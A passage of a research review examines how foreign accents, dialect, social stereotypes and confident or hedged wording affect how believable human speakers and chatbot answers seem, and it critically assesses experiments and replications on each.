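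The ratings of the Czech speakers don't fit the fluency account well. Lev-Ari said in her talk that non-native listeners find a foreign accent as hard to follow as native listeners do, unless it resembles their own. Czech students should therefore have found Czech-accented English easier to follow, and more believable, than English with a French, Arabic or Russian accent of similar strength. They rated the two groups about the same. Loyalty to their own group should also have raised the Czech speakers' ratings, but it didn't.

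### The Polish recordings

Lev-Ari next manipulated fluency directly in a study with Grabka, *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers*. They randomly assigned 220 native speakers of British English to hear eight short stories, either from British speakers or from speakers with a Polish accent. All participants then rated 50 trivia statements, half in each accent, on a 100-point scale. If people believe unfamiliar speech less because it is hard to process, practice with the accent should make them doubt it less.

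The results matched the prediction. Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) recalculated the averages from the original data in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*. Among listeners who had heard British stories, statements averaged 60.5 in a British voice and 38.2 in a Polish one, a gap of 22 points. Among those who had heard Polish stories, the averages were 58.0 and 43.8, a gap of 14. At the end, all the listeners wrote down eight Polish-accented sentences containing 60 content words in total. Those who had practice with the accent got about 52 of the words right, and those who didn't got about 36. Grabka and Lev-Ari estimate that better comprehension accounted for 90% of the effect of practice on belief.

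That estimate is probably too high. The sentences in the comprehension test came from the stories, so listeners who had practised with the Polish accent had already heard the exact recordings, while the others had heard the same sentences only from British speakers. The statistical method is also limited because the experimenters randomly assigned the stories but not how well listeners understood the accent, and people who are good at following accents may differ in other ways that affect belief.

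The gap is also surprisingly large, at 22% of the scale compared with about 5% in 2010. In her talk, Lev-Ari said the most common ratings were around 10 to 15 for Polish speakers and 70 to 80 for British ones. Listeners were therefore often confident that a statement in a Polish accent was false, which seems a lot to attribute to a little extra effort. Lev-Ari acknowledged that this study did not control for prejudice, and that prejudice may explain why a large gap remained after practice.

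Barlow and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same recordings in November 2022, after registering their plan in advance. They recruited 222 people in England through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the data from 216. Neither accent nor practice had a significant effect on the ratings, which averaged between 53.2 and 54.8 in all four combinations of the two. Practice did not improve comprehension either, and both groups wrote down about 50 of the 60 words correctly.

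Barlow and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the difference. Their instructions had not told people to use the whole scale, so they adjusted for how widely each person's ratings were spread, and still found no effect. The results also stayed the same after they removed slow participants, people who knew some Polish and people whose social circle was not mainly British, which left 189 participants. FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the exposure study and records it as failed.

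### Repeated statements and many speakers

Lorenzoni and colleagues compared the effect of accent with that of repetition, which makes a statement easier to process and reliably increases belief in it (the illusory truth effect). In the first phase, 60 Italian listeners heard 40 statements and said whether each was interesting. After five minutes of arithmetic, they rated how true the same statements and 40 new ones were, from 1 to 6. Each listener heard either only native speakers of Italian or only foreign speakers, so that nobody would compare the two. There were 20 speakers in each group, and the foreign speakers came from 16 countries and had strong accents.

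Repetition raised the average rating from 3.58 to 4.17 for native speakers and from 3.50 to 4.15 for foreign speakers. The task could therefore detect an effect of fluency, which was about the same for both accents. For new statements, the fairest comparison with the 2010 study, the 0.08-point difference between native and foreign speakers was not significant.

A separate group of 109 people rated the speakers' personalities and scored the foreign speakers lower on eight of eleven traits, including competence and honesty. None of these traits helped explain the truth ratings. As in Switzerland, people thought less of foreign speakers in some respects but did not believe their statements any less.

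The table sets out the main experiments that compared native and foreign speakers directly.

| Study | Listeners | Voices | Average ratings or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, no warning | 28 Americans | 3 native, 3 mild accents, 3 heavy accents | Native 7.59, mild 6.95, heavy 6.84 (14 cm line) |
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, with warning | 27 native English speakers | The same recordings | Native 7.47, mild 7.52, heavy 6.9 (14 cm line) |
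| Souza and Markman | 65 students in Texas | 1 native, 2 Brazilian, 2 Korean | No difference (1 to 10) |
| Stocker | 377 people in Switzerland | French, Swiss-German, Italian and English accents | No difference |
| Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl | 121 non-native students in Prague and Łódź | 3 British, 3 American, 3 Czech, 3 other foreign | Native speakers believed more, but no significant difference between American and Czech speakers (7-point scale) |
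| Grabka and Lev-Ari | 220 British | 6 British, 8 Polish | British 60.5, Polish 38.2; after practice 58.0 and 43.8 (0 to 100) |
| Barlow and colleagues | 216 British | The same recordings | 53.2 to 54.8 in every condition (0 to 100) |
| Lorenzoni and colleagues | 60 Italians | 20 native, 20 foreign | Native 3.58, foreign 3.50 for new statements (1 to 6) |

### Why the results disagree

Nobody appears to have combined these experiments in a meta-analysis, and their methods differ so much that an average might not mean much. The proposed explanations can still be checked against the individual results.

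The experiments that found a difference had 27, 28, 121 and 220 listeners, and those that found none had 60, 65, 216 and 377, so sample size doesn't separate the two groups. The 2010 estimates are still imprecise because their samples were small, and a small study that reaches statistical significance is likely to exaggerate the true effect.

The number of speakers is a more serious problem. Lev-Ari and Keysar's analysis allowed for differences among listeners and among statements but not among speakers, and they had only three speakers for each kind of accent. Three unusually convincing native voices could have produced the gap. In the Czech study, the difference between British and American speakers was not significant, but it was large enough to make the contrast between native and foreign speakers less clear, so credibility may depend on who reads the statements. Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl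 summarise work by De Meo and colleagues on Chinese speakers of Italian, which found that pitch range and the length of pauses affected credibility more than the strength of the accent did. Lorenzoni and colleagues had by far the most speakers and found no effect. But the choice of speakers can't explain why the two experiments with Polish accents disagree, because both used the same voices.

The null studies may have found no effect because their listeners understood the accents easily. Barlow and colleagues use this explanation to defend the fluency account, in which an accent lowers belief only if it makes speech harder to process. Their listeners understood the Polish speakers well with or without practice, so there may have been no difficulty to mistake for falsehood. Most of them knew something of another language, and regular contact with varied accents could have made them better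 listeners. If the accents caused no difficulty, the replication failed to reproduce the accent effect but did not test its proposed cause. Lorenzoni and colleagues' listeners also found the foreign speakers about as intelligible as the native ones, even though they noticed the accents.

The logic is sound, but the evidence is incomplete. Barlow and colleagues tested comprehension only with Polish-accented sentences, so they can't show that the Polish speakers were as easy to understand as the British ones. In Grabka and Lev-Ari's original study, listeners wrote down about 52 words correctly after practice, slightly more than the 50 in the replication, and still rated British speakers 14 points higher. If that level of comprehension was enough to remove the gap in 2022, it should have removed most of it in the original study too. The comparison is not exact, because the practised listeners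 were writing down recordings they had already heard, and may have understood new Polish speech less well.

Listeners can also understand speech well without processing it easily. Grabka and Lev-Ari start from the premise that foreign-accented speech is harder to process "even when it is fully understood". If that is right, the Polish accent should have taken Barlow and colleagues' listeners some effort to process, and the fluency account predicts at least a small loss of belief. Its supporters could reply that only difficulty the listener notices will lower belief. They would then need to measure that difficulty separately, in the same listeners and during the same task. Otherwise they could explain any null result by saying that the accent must have been easy.

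Attitudes may have changed between studies, or differed from place to place. Barlow and colleagues mention Brexit, the pandemic and shifts in migration as possible influences on how British people respond to Polish speakers. But Grabka and Lev-Ari planned their study shortly before the pandemic, so a 22-point gap would have had to disappear in two or three years, which seems too fast for a change in attitudes alone. Barlow and colleagues also asked listeners how far they agreed with stereotypes about Polish migrants. Those with more negative views gave lower ratings to Polish and British speakers alike, so there was no sign that prejudice lowered belief in Polish speakers specifically. Listeners may, however, have hidden their views or been unaware of them.

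Differences in recruitment are another possibility. Grabka and Lev-Ari recruited participants through contacts, mailing lists and social media, and many worked in the public sector. Barlow and colleagues didn't know how many, and could not match their sample to the original.

Some listeners may even favour foreign speakers. Lorenzoni and colleagues describe their earlier experiment, in which people read trivia statements with a short biography of a native or a foreign speaker. Because the statements were written, they were equally easy to process, and people believed the foreign speaker more. Lorenzoni and colleagues proposed that people are lenient towards foreigners and assume that a foreigner may know things they don't. If this leniency is real, it could cancel out the loss of credibility from difficult speech and produce a null result, and the balance between the two could vary across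 studies.

*Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age* (2024) offers some indirect support for leniency. In one experiment, 49 German listeners gave the same average rating, 5.9 out of 14, to adults with a foreign accent and to German children aged 6 to 11. In another, 27 listeners gave the children 6.7 and native German adults 6.3. Together, the results suggest that foreign adults are no less believable than native ones. But no listener compared the two groups of adults, and one experiment took place online and the other in a laboratory. People may also feel warmer towards children, which would explain why the children were rated higher than native adults even if listeners were not being lenient.

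Researchers in neighbouring fields still treat the influence of accent on credibility as settled. For example, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) describes accent as a well-known influence on how credible a source seems. Most of the evidence it cites is about other judgments, such as how warm or competent a job candidate appears and how truthful an eyewitness seems. An accent could affect all of these and still have little influence on belief in a trivia statement, the pattern Lorenzoni and colleagues found.

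The null results limit how large that influence could be. Based on a rough calculation from the standard errors in Barlow and colleagues' analysis, there could still be a gap of about 5 points out of 100 in either direction. That rules out anything like the 22 points in the original study, but not the gap for mild accents in 2010, which would be 4.6 points on the same scale. By a similar calculation for Lorenzoni and colleagues' new statements, native speakers could have an advantage of up to about a quarter of a point on the 6-point scale, or roughly 5% of its range. Both studies are therefore compatible with either a small penalty for a foreign accent or none.

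## Dialect, social stereotypes and trust in human speakers and chatbots

A voice can also affect belief by showing which group the speaker belongs to. A listener who recognises a regional accent may apply their beliefs about people from that region to the speaker, even if every word was easy to follow. This effect doesn't depend on processing fluency, so it could occur with typed dialect as well as speech.

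### Competence and warmth

Psychologists often describe stereotypes along two dimensions, competence (traits such as intelligence, education and confidence) and warmth (traits such as sincerity, tolerance and good nature). According to the stereotype content model, which Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002, people can rate a group high on one and low on the other. The two dimensions roughly match an older division of credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. To accept a stranger's claim, a listener needs to think that the stranger knows the answer and is being honest. If people stereotype a group as warm but incompetent, its accent could therefore make a claim more believable by making the speaker seem honest, and less believable by making the speaker seem ill-informed.

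The evidence is stronger for competence. Roessel and colleagues, who cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Fuertes and colleagues, write that listeners fairly consistently rate accented speakers lower on competence but seldom rate them higher on warmth. Kuyucu (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, cites the same meta-analysis among others and concludes that listeners usually find non-standard speakers at least as warm as standard ones. Both summaries can be right if listeners usually rate the two groups as equally warm, but then warmth would not make up for the lower competence ratings. A 2025 meta-analysis by Maindidze and colleagues found that stereotypes of competence, and to a lesser extent warmth, predicted discrimination against accented candidates in job interviews. As in most of this research, the listeners judged a person rather than a claim.

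The speaker's particular group matters too. Kuyucu describes a study by Hosoda and Stone-Romero in which people were less willing to hire English speakers with a Japanese accent than those with a French one, even after the researchers accounted for how easy the speakers were to understand. Other researchers put more weight on the standard variety itself. Because institutions use it, people come to regard it as correct and every other variety as a mistake, whoever speaks it. Sociolinguists call this belief standard language ideology, and the people it disadvantages often share it. In one experiment, Korean speakers of English rated native speakers more favourably than fellow Koreans with a Korean accent.

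Stereotypes can also affect how difficult speech seems. Hansen and Dovidio had one person record English in both a Latino and an Asian accent. Americans who favoured social hierarchy said the Latino accent was harder to understand. In Lev-Ari and Keysar's second experiment, listeners believed speakers less when they found them harder to follow, but some of that reported difficulty may have come from a stereotype.

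### A Turkish experiment with personal stories

For her master's thesis at Sabancı University in Istanbul, Kuyucu tested fluency, group stereotypes and standard language ideology against one another. She recruited 137 Turkish adults who described their own speech as close to standard "Istanbul Turkish". Each heard eight short stories in Turkish, supposedly told by people describing an interesting event from the previous summer. Two speakers had a standard accent, two a standard accent with white noise added, two an Eastern Anatolian accent and two an Italian accent.

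Kuyucu chose the accents after a preliminary study with 66 people. They rated Eastern Anatolian speakers lowest in social status, at 3.12 out of 7, and Italian speakers about as high as standard speakers. Both accents were harder to follow than standard speech. Few listeners could identify the foreign accents, so in the main study she gave the speakers typical names, such as Franco for an Italian and Baran for an Eastern Anatolian.

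The three explanations predict different results. If a non-standard accent lowers a speaker's credibility, listeners should doubt both the Eastern Anatolian and the Italian speakers. If low group status is responsible, they should doubt only the Eastern Anatolian speakers. If fluency is responsible, they should doubt everyone except the standard speakers heard without noise. Listeners rated each story from 1 ("definitely a lie") to 7 ("definitely true").

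Dividing the speakers into standard and non-standard explained the ratings best. Contrary to Kuyucu's expectation, listeners rated the non-standard speakers 0.39 points more truthful. They also considered them less competent but warmer, and Kuyucu concludes that this warmth made them seem more truthful.

Her figures don't support that conclusion. She used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each trait. Seeming more competent raised standard speakers' truthfulness ratings by 0.10 points, and seeming less warm lowered them by 0.10. These effects cancel out, so something else must account for the non-standard speakers' 0.33-point lead in this analysis. The warmth estimate is also uncertain, because listeners rated warmth and truthfulness together, and believing a story may make its teller seem warmer.

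The recordings may have produced some of the difference. Each accent had only two speakers, who told one story each, and the analysis accounted for differences among listeners but not among speakers or stories. Kuyucu had picked stories that seemed similarly believable to listeners in the preliminary study, but two of the eight were later replacements that those listeners had not heard. One or two dull stories from the standard speakers, or an Italian speaker who sounded particularly sincere, could have noticeably affected the results.

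### Whether the result applies to factual claims

A person describing last summer presumably knows what happened, so the listener mainly has to decide whether they are being honest. A speaker who says "Ants don't sleep" may be honest and still be wrong. Competence should therefore matter more for facts and warmth more for anecdotes, so a non-standard accent that makes a personal story more believable might make a factual claim less believable.

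Kuyucu makes this argument and supports it with her earlier study with Mouratidis, in which Turkish listeners found science news less plausible in an Eastern Anatolian accent than in a standard one. The reversal is what we would expect if the argument is right, and both studies used the same language and had one accent in common. But they were separate experiments and may have differed in more than the type of message. A better test would have the same speakers tell personal stories and state facts to the same listeners.

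The trivia experiments fit the argument less well, because Lorenzoni and colleagues found that participants believed foreign speakers about as much as native speakers, even though the foreign speakers were rated less competent.

If this argument applies to chatbots, dialect would lower trust more often than raise it, because users often want facts and a chatbot has no personal experiences to tell stories about. However, users know that a chatbot did not grow up in the community whose dialect it uses, so they may not apply stereotypes about that community to it. They may instead see the dialect as an imitation.

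### Chatbots that use their users' own variety

In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), two groups of Americans worked with a chatbot that wrote either in standard American English or in a variety they used themselves. The first group was 498 Black Americans who often used African American English, and the second was 487 LGBTQ+ people who often used Queer slang, which has close links to drag performance and to African American English.

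Participants watched two videos, each under a minute long: Daniel Simons's film of people passing basketballs, in which many viewers fail to notice a gorilla, and Richard Wiseman's colour-changing card trick. After each video, they were asked ten questions about details that few people would remember, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, an agent called Blue or Red offered the beginning of an answer. The standard agent might write "Of course, I think it's...", and the dialect agent "Fa sho, I feel like it's...". Participants then chose either "Use Agent Blue's response" or "I'll figure it out myself".

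The experimenters told participants that they would gain points for accepting a correct suggestion, lose points for accepting a wrong one, and get none for working out the answer themselves, but nobody actually calculated the points. Each participant used one agent for each video, and the experimenters varied the order. Reliance was the share of suggestions that a person accepted.

Basoah and colleagues found that African American English speakers relied less on the agent that wrote in their dialect, accepting 68.4% of its suggestions and 72.0% of the standard agent's. Queer slang speakers accepted 68.7% of the slang agent's suggestions and 71.2% of the standard agent's, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected people to rely more on the agent that wrote as they did.

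The table shows all the comparisons. Here d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, not the d′ of signal detection theory. Positive values favour the standard agent.

| Measure | African American English speakers (399) | Queer slang speakers (406) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 72.0% standard, 68.4% dialect (d = 0.12, p = 0.03) | 71.2% standard, 68.7% slang (d = 0.08, p = 0.09) |
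| Trust | d = 0.19 | No significant difference (d = −0.03) |
| Satisfaction | d = 0.20 | No significant difference (d = 0.07) |
| Less frustration | d = 0.22 | d = 0.25 |
| Social presence | No significant difference (d = −0.06) | d = −0.23 |
| Chose the standard agent overall | 70% | 50% |

Even the statistically significant differences are small, since a d of 0.2 is a small effect by a common rule of thumb. The clearest result is that 279 of 399 African American English speakers preferred the standard agent in the final choice.

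The trust questionnaire asked whether the agent was honest, trustworthy, dependable and reliable. This combined sincerity with competence, so the average can't show which of them the dialect lowered. The social presence items asked about qualities such as human warmth and sociability. Queer slang speakers rated the slang agent higher on these but did not trust it more. So greater warmth did not come with greater trust, as Kuyucu's explanation of the Turkish results would suggest.

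*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment. People wrote more to a chatbot with a more humanlike design, but on average they did not entrust significantly more points to it in a game with real incentives. The effect on the points they entrusted varied between groups of users.

### What the abstract claims

According to the paper's abstract, "both AAE and Queer slang speakers relied more on the SAELM" (the standard agent) and had more positive perceptions of it. For Queer slang speakers, the difference in reliance averaged 2.5 percentage points and could plausibly be due to chance. They did find the standard agent less frustrating, but they felt more social presence from the slang agent, and their trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two. The results section reports all this accurately.

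Dialect and slang could easily have equally large effects on reliance, so the results also don't show that only dialect lowers it. A rough calculation from the published p-values puts the standard agent's advantage at between 0.3 and 6.8 points for African American English speakers and between −0.3 and 5.3 points for Queer slang speakers, and these ranges overlap heavily. For trust, a similar calculation suggests that the gap between the groups is unlikely to be chance. But the groups saw different phrases, so the gap may have come from the wording as well as from the people.

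The abstract gives the full samples of 498 and 487, but the statistical comparisons used only 399 and 406. Basoah and colleagues kept only people who said that one agent "definitely" used their variety and the other did "not at all". The results therefore exclude anyone who thought the dialect agent sounded only partly like a speaker of their variety.

### Problems with the wording

OpenAI's language model GPT-4 translated the standard phrases into African American English with the help of example sentences. For Queer slang, it wrote greetings in the voices of drag performers and other celebrities. The experimenters then showed the phrases to panels of five people, who did not have to speak the intended variety, and kept the phrases that at least four of them identified as that variety. People could therefore recognise the dialect in these phrases, but it may still have sounded unnatural.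 An exaggerated imitation might pass this check more easily than a subtle one.

Some of the translations also changed how certain the agent seemed. "I'm fairly certain it's" became "kinda certain it's", and "I'm somewhat confident it's" became "I'm kinda sure it be". Participants who accepted fewer of these suggestions may have been responding sensibly to weaker confidence. The Queer slang phrases did not have this problem because they changed only the greeting, as when "Hi friend, I'm fairly certain it's" became "Hi henny, I'm fairly certain it's". The hedges might therefore explain part of the difference in trust between the two groups.

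"It be" may also be bad grammar in the dialect. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Finding A Voice* that this "be" marks something that happens regularly, as in "She be working late". One video in the experiment used "it be" to introduce the colour of a watch, which isn't something that happens regularly. Someone who speaks the dialect could have taken this as a sign that the agent didn't speak it.

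A more basic limitation is that no participant saw an answer. Basoah and colleagues withheld the answers so that people would not judge how plausible each one was. Their measure of reliance therefore shows how willing people were to accept an agent's answer before seeing it. It can't show whether dialect made true or false claims seem less true, or whether people were right to rely more on the standard agent.

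### Dislike of the dialect or of the imitation

Participants' comments suggest two reasons for preferring the standard agent. Some expressed the stereotype that their own dialect signals less competence. One said the standard agent "sounds like an intelligent being", while the other seemed not to know proper English. Others objected to the imitation. One African American English speaker said that the dialect agent "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another disliked the idea of AI using such language, especially if its programmer was not Black. Some Queer slang speakers also saw the imitation as mockery, but about a third of that group's comments expressed positive emotions about the slang agent, including one from a person who enjoyed "being called diva".

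Finch and colleagues provide some evidence that separates the two reasons. They took 100 written conversations in which a chatbot played a role such as a doctor, teacher or shop assistant, and had three language models rewrite the chatbot's lines in African American English at low, medium and high strength. Twelve students who regularly used the dialect rated the standard version best on every quality, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and suitability for the role. The high-strength versions scored worst. They contained more than three respellings per turn to suggest pronunciation, which Finch and colleagues think made the dialect seem exaggerated and offensive.

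Eight students then rated spoken versions of the conversations. They rated a chatbot with an African American voice and standard wording highest overall, above one that said the same words in a standard American voice. If these students had thought African American speakers were less competent, the voice should have lowered the chatbot's ratings too. Clumsy written dialect is therefore a more likely reason for the low ratings than attitudes toward its speakers. But there were only eight raters and one voice of each kind, so the students may just have preferred the sound of one recording.

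Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, found a more favourable reaction to the dialect itself. They asked 228 Black Americans to judge continuations of interviews and social media posts, without saying whether a person or a model had written them. The judges generally disagreed that the models' African American English was mocking or that they would be offended if a chatbot wrote it, though they found Llama's continuations of social media posts slightly mocking on average. They also judged that GPT-4o mini's continuations of the interviews contained more noticeable features of the dialect than what the speakers had really said, rating them 1.18 and 0.18 respectively on a scale from −2 to 2.

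The judges read a passage that began with a Black speaker's or writer's own words, so dialect was a natural way to continue it. In Basoah and colleagues' study, an agent used the dialect to address participants while helping them with a memory test. The different reactions suggest that people may accept dialect in a text but find it disrespectful when a chatbot uses it to talk to them. But the studies also used different models and prompts, so the quality of the dialect may explain some of the difference.

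### When people want a chatbot to use dialect

Sandoval and colleagues also asked 104 Black Americans which variety a language model should use in several situations. The options were standard English, African American English, automatic adaptation to the user, an option to switch, and no preference. Most chose either standard English or the option to switch. Standard English was especially popular for formal uses such as email, and people were more open to African American English in casual ones such as text messages. Participants in Basoah and colleagues' study could not choose the variety, and their task resembled a test. They might have responded more favorably to the dialect agent in a casual conversation.

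People also have little experience of chatbots that write in African American English. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) sent chatbots the same requests in several varieties of English and measured how far the replies moved towards the user's variety. On a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (a full match), five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.009 for African American English, compared with 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling and 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. The models can write in the dialect if asked. When Kou and colleagues told one open model to reply in the user's variety, it used African American English features at 57% of the rate in authentic text.

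One participant in Basoah and colleagues' study said the standard agent sounded "normal and like an actual AI". Such preferences may partly reflect what people are used to, and Finch and colleagues suggest they could change as people encounter chatbots with more varied language. None of the studies here followed users long enough to test this.

The amount and kind of dialect also matter. Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, asked linguists who were native speakers of different English dialects to separate features a user might write from those that suit a chatbot. The linguists rejected up to 90% of the grammatical features in a standard reference database as unsuitable for a chatbot, depending on the dialect. Every linguist accepted "like" as a common filler word, as in "I am, like, really tired", but none wanted a chatbot to use it.

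Oh and colleagues then showed other native speakers two versions of a chatbot's reply. One used a typical user's dialect features, and the other was limited to features that the linguists considered suitable. Three speakers each of Australian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English took part. On average, they preferred the restricted version in 81% of pairs and the user-like version in 4%. They chose the restricted version in 99% of pairs for Irish English, but only 53% for Indian English.

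These speakers did not compare either version with standard American English, so the result shows which version they preferred but not whether they wanted dialect at all. The restricted version relies heavily on vocabulary and spelling. An Irish user might read "hot press" instead of "linen closet", or "organise" instead of "organize", and few people would think a writer less competent for either. African American English was not among the dialects tested, and Sandoval and colleagues note that grammar is what mainly distinguishes it. Removing most of that grammar might make a chatbot's African American English less likely to offend, but it would leave little of the dialect.

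## Confident, hedged, warm and longer answers as people judge them

Listeners also look for signs of how confident a speaker is, how much effort they have made and whether they mean well. "I'm certain it's fungus" suggests knowledge, a long explanation suggests effort, and "Happy to help!" suggests goodwill. These signs don't depend on an accent or a social group, so they work in typed answers too. They may be weaker evidence from a chatbot than from a person, because a prompt can add or remove them.

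### Hedges and hesitations in court

Some of the earliest research on this kind of wording concerned witnesses. Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978), in *Power of Language*, studied how witnesses spoke in more than 150 hours of recordings, which covered all the criminal trials in one North Carolina court in the summer of 1974. Researchers came to call a style "powerless" if it contained many hedges, hesitations and tag questions such as "isn't it?". *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987), which used a simulated trial, found that speakers with few hedges and hesitations seemed the most authoritative. Hedges and hesitations also affected how guilty people thought the defendant was.

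Other experiments also generally found that people who avoid powerless language seem more intelligent, competent and credible. Early studies did not show that these speakers were more persuasive, though, so their style may have changed how people saw them more than whether people believed what they said.

### Comparing people's confidence with a model's

Whether people read a chatbot's certainty correctly depends on their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated person gives each of 100 answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70 should be right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A person who says "60%" for every answer from a chatbot that is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

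Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both. For calibration, they sorted answers into bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

n_b is the number of answers in a band, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the average confidence in that band and acc_b is the share of its answers that were right. A score of 0 is perfect. They measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

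In the experiments, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia. For the exam questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

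With the models' ordinary explanations, people's AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' own confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these scores correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 for people and about 1 for the models. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about their mistakes that readers could not get from the text.

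People also thought the answers to the exam questions were more accurate than they were. Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging accuracy. For GPT-3.5, their calibration error was 0.289, compared with 0.292 for everyone else. But the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the three models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Participants used to a more reliable chatbot may therefore have looked more overconfident here than they would be in daily use.

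### Changing the certainty and the length

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. They combined each level of confidence with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

Participants' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty and in length. Longer answers did not help them tell right from wrong, as their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Extra length thus biased participants towards believing the answer.

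The certainty wording sometimes also changed the explanation. One question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the answer was their velocity. The long "not sure" version suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader may have doubted this version because of the bad physics rather than the uncertain wording. The versions with no explanation don't have this problem, since they differ by only a word or two.

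The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, such as "not sure" on an answer the model gave a low probability. Both calibration and discrimination improved. This was a simulation, so nobody used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently reliable.

Participants got better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. This suggests that warning people an answer is doubtful is of limited use when they have no better source.

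### Hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an "AI system". The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were right.

In two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right.

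| Group | Agreed with the AI | Gave the right answer | Willing to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had the same effects, but not significantly. Participants with no AI did best, because half of the AI's answers were wrong and those with access to it searched much less on their own.

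Random hedges probably made people more accurate because people trusted this system far too much, so almost any extra caution helped. They agreed with it about 81% of the time, but it was right only 50% of the time. The caution seems to have spread to answers without hedges. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

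Random hedges would be less useful from a more accurate system. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. That averages to a gain of 2.7 points if the AI is right half the time, but a loss of 1.9 points if it is right 90% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives a gain of 1.8 points at 50% and a loss of 9.0 points at 90%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and they leave out any general increase in caution. But current chatbots are right much more than half the time, so the benefit that Kim and colleagues found may not apply to them.

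### Relying on an answer before seeing it

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested confidence phrases in a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening of each answer from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the agent. Basoah and colleagues' study of dialect used a similar setup.

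People relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the phrase was confident and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. They also relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it used plain openings such as "The answer is", which express neither certainty nor doubt.

Chatbots often leave hedges out. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that a model's default answers lacked words such as "might" and "possibly". Human preferences may partly explain this. Developers train chatbots on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Zhou and colleagues found hedges slightly more often in the rejected answers (5.02%) than in the chosen ones (4.47%). A scoring model trained on such choices also gave hedged answers its lowest scores.

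In three further versions of the game, players saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. As in the dialect study, players gained or lost one point each time they relied on Marvin. Each version had 25 new players and 50 rounds.

When Marvin was confident only when right and doubtful only when wrong, players made the correct choice 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, Marvin gave five wrong answers confidently in the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, even though Marvin's wording was reliable by then. In the underconfident version, Marvin hedged five correct answers early on. Players chose correctly 66% of the time at first and 98% later, so they recovered from the needless hedging but not fully from the false confidence. The groups were small. The researchers also removed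 the worst-scoring 20% of participants to exclude careless ones, so the scores are probably higher than ordinary users would get.

The meaning of a phrase also depends on what else the chatbot says. In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 50 people play with two agents. Both used moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one mixed them with very confident phrases and the other with doubtful ones. People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57.4% when the doubtful one did. "Pretty sure" probably sounds less confident when an agent usually sounds certain. A persona that changes how often a chatbot sounds certain could therefore change how users understand its remaining hedges.

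### Hedges that track mistakes and hedges that don't

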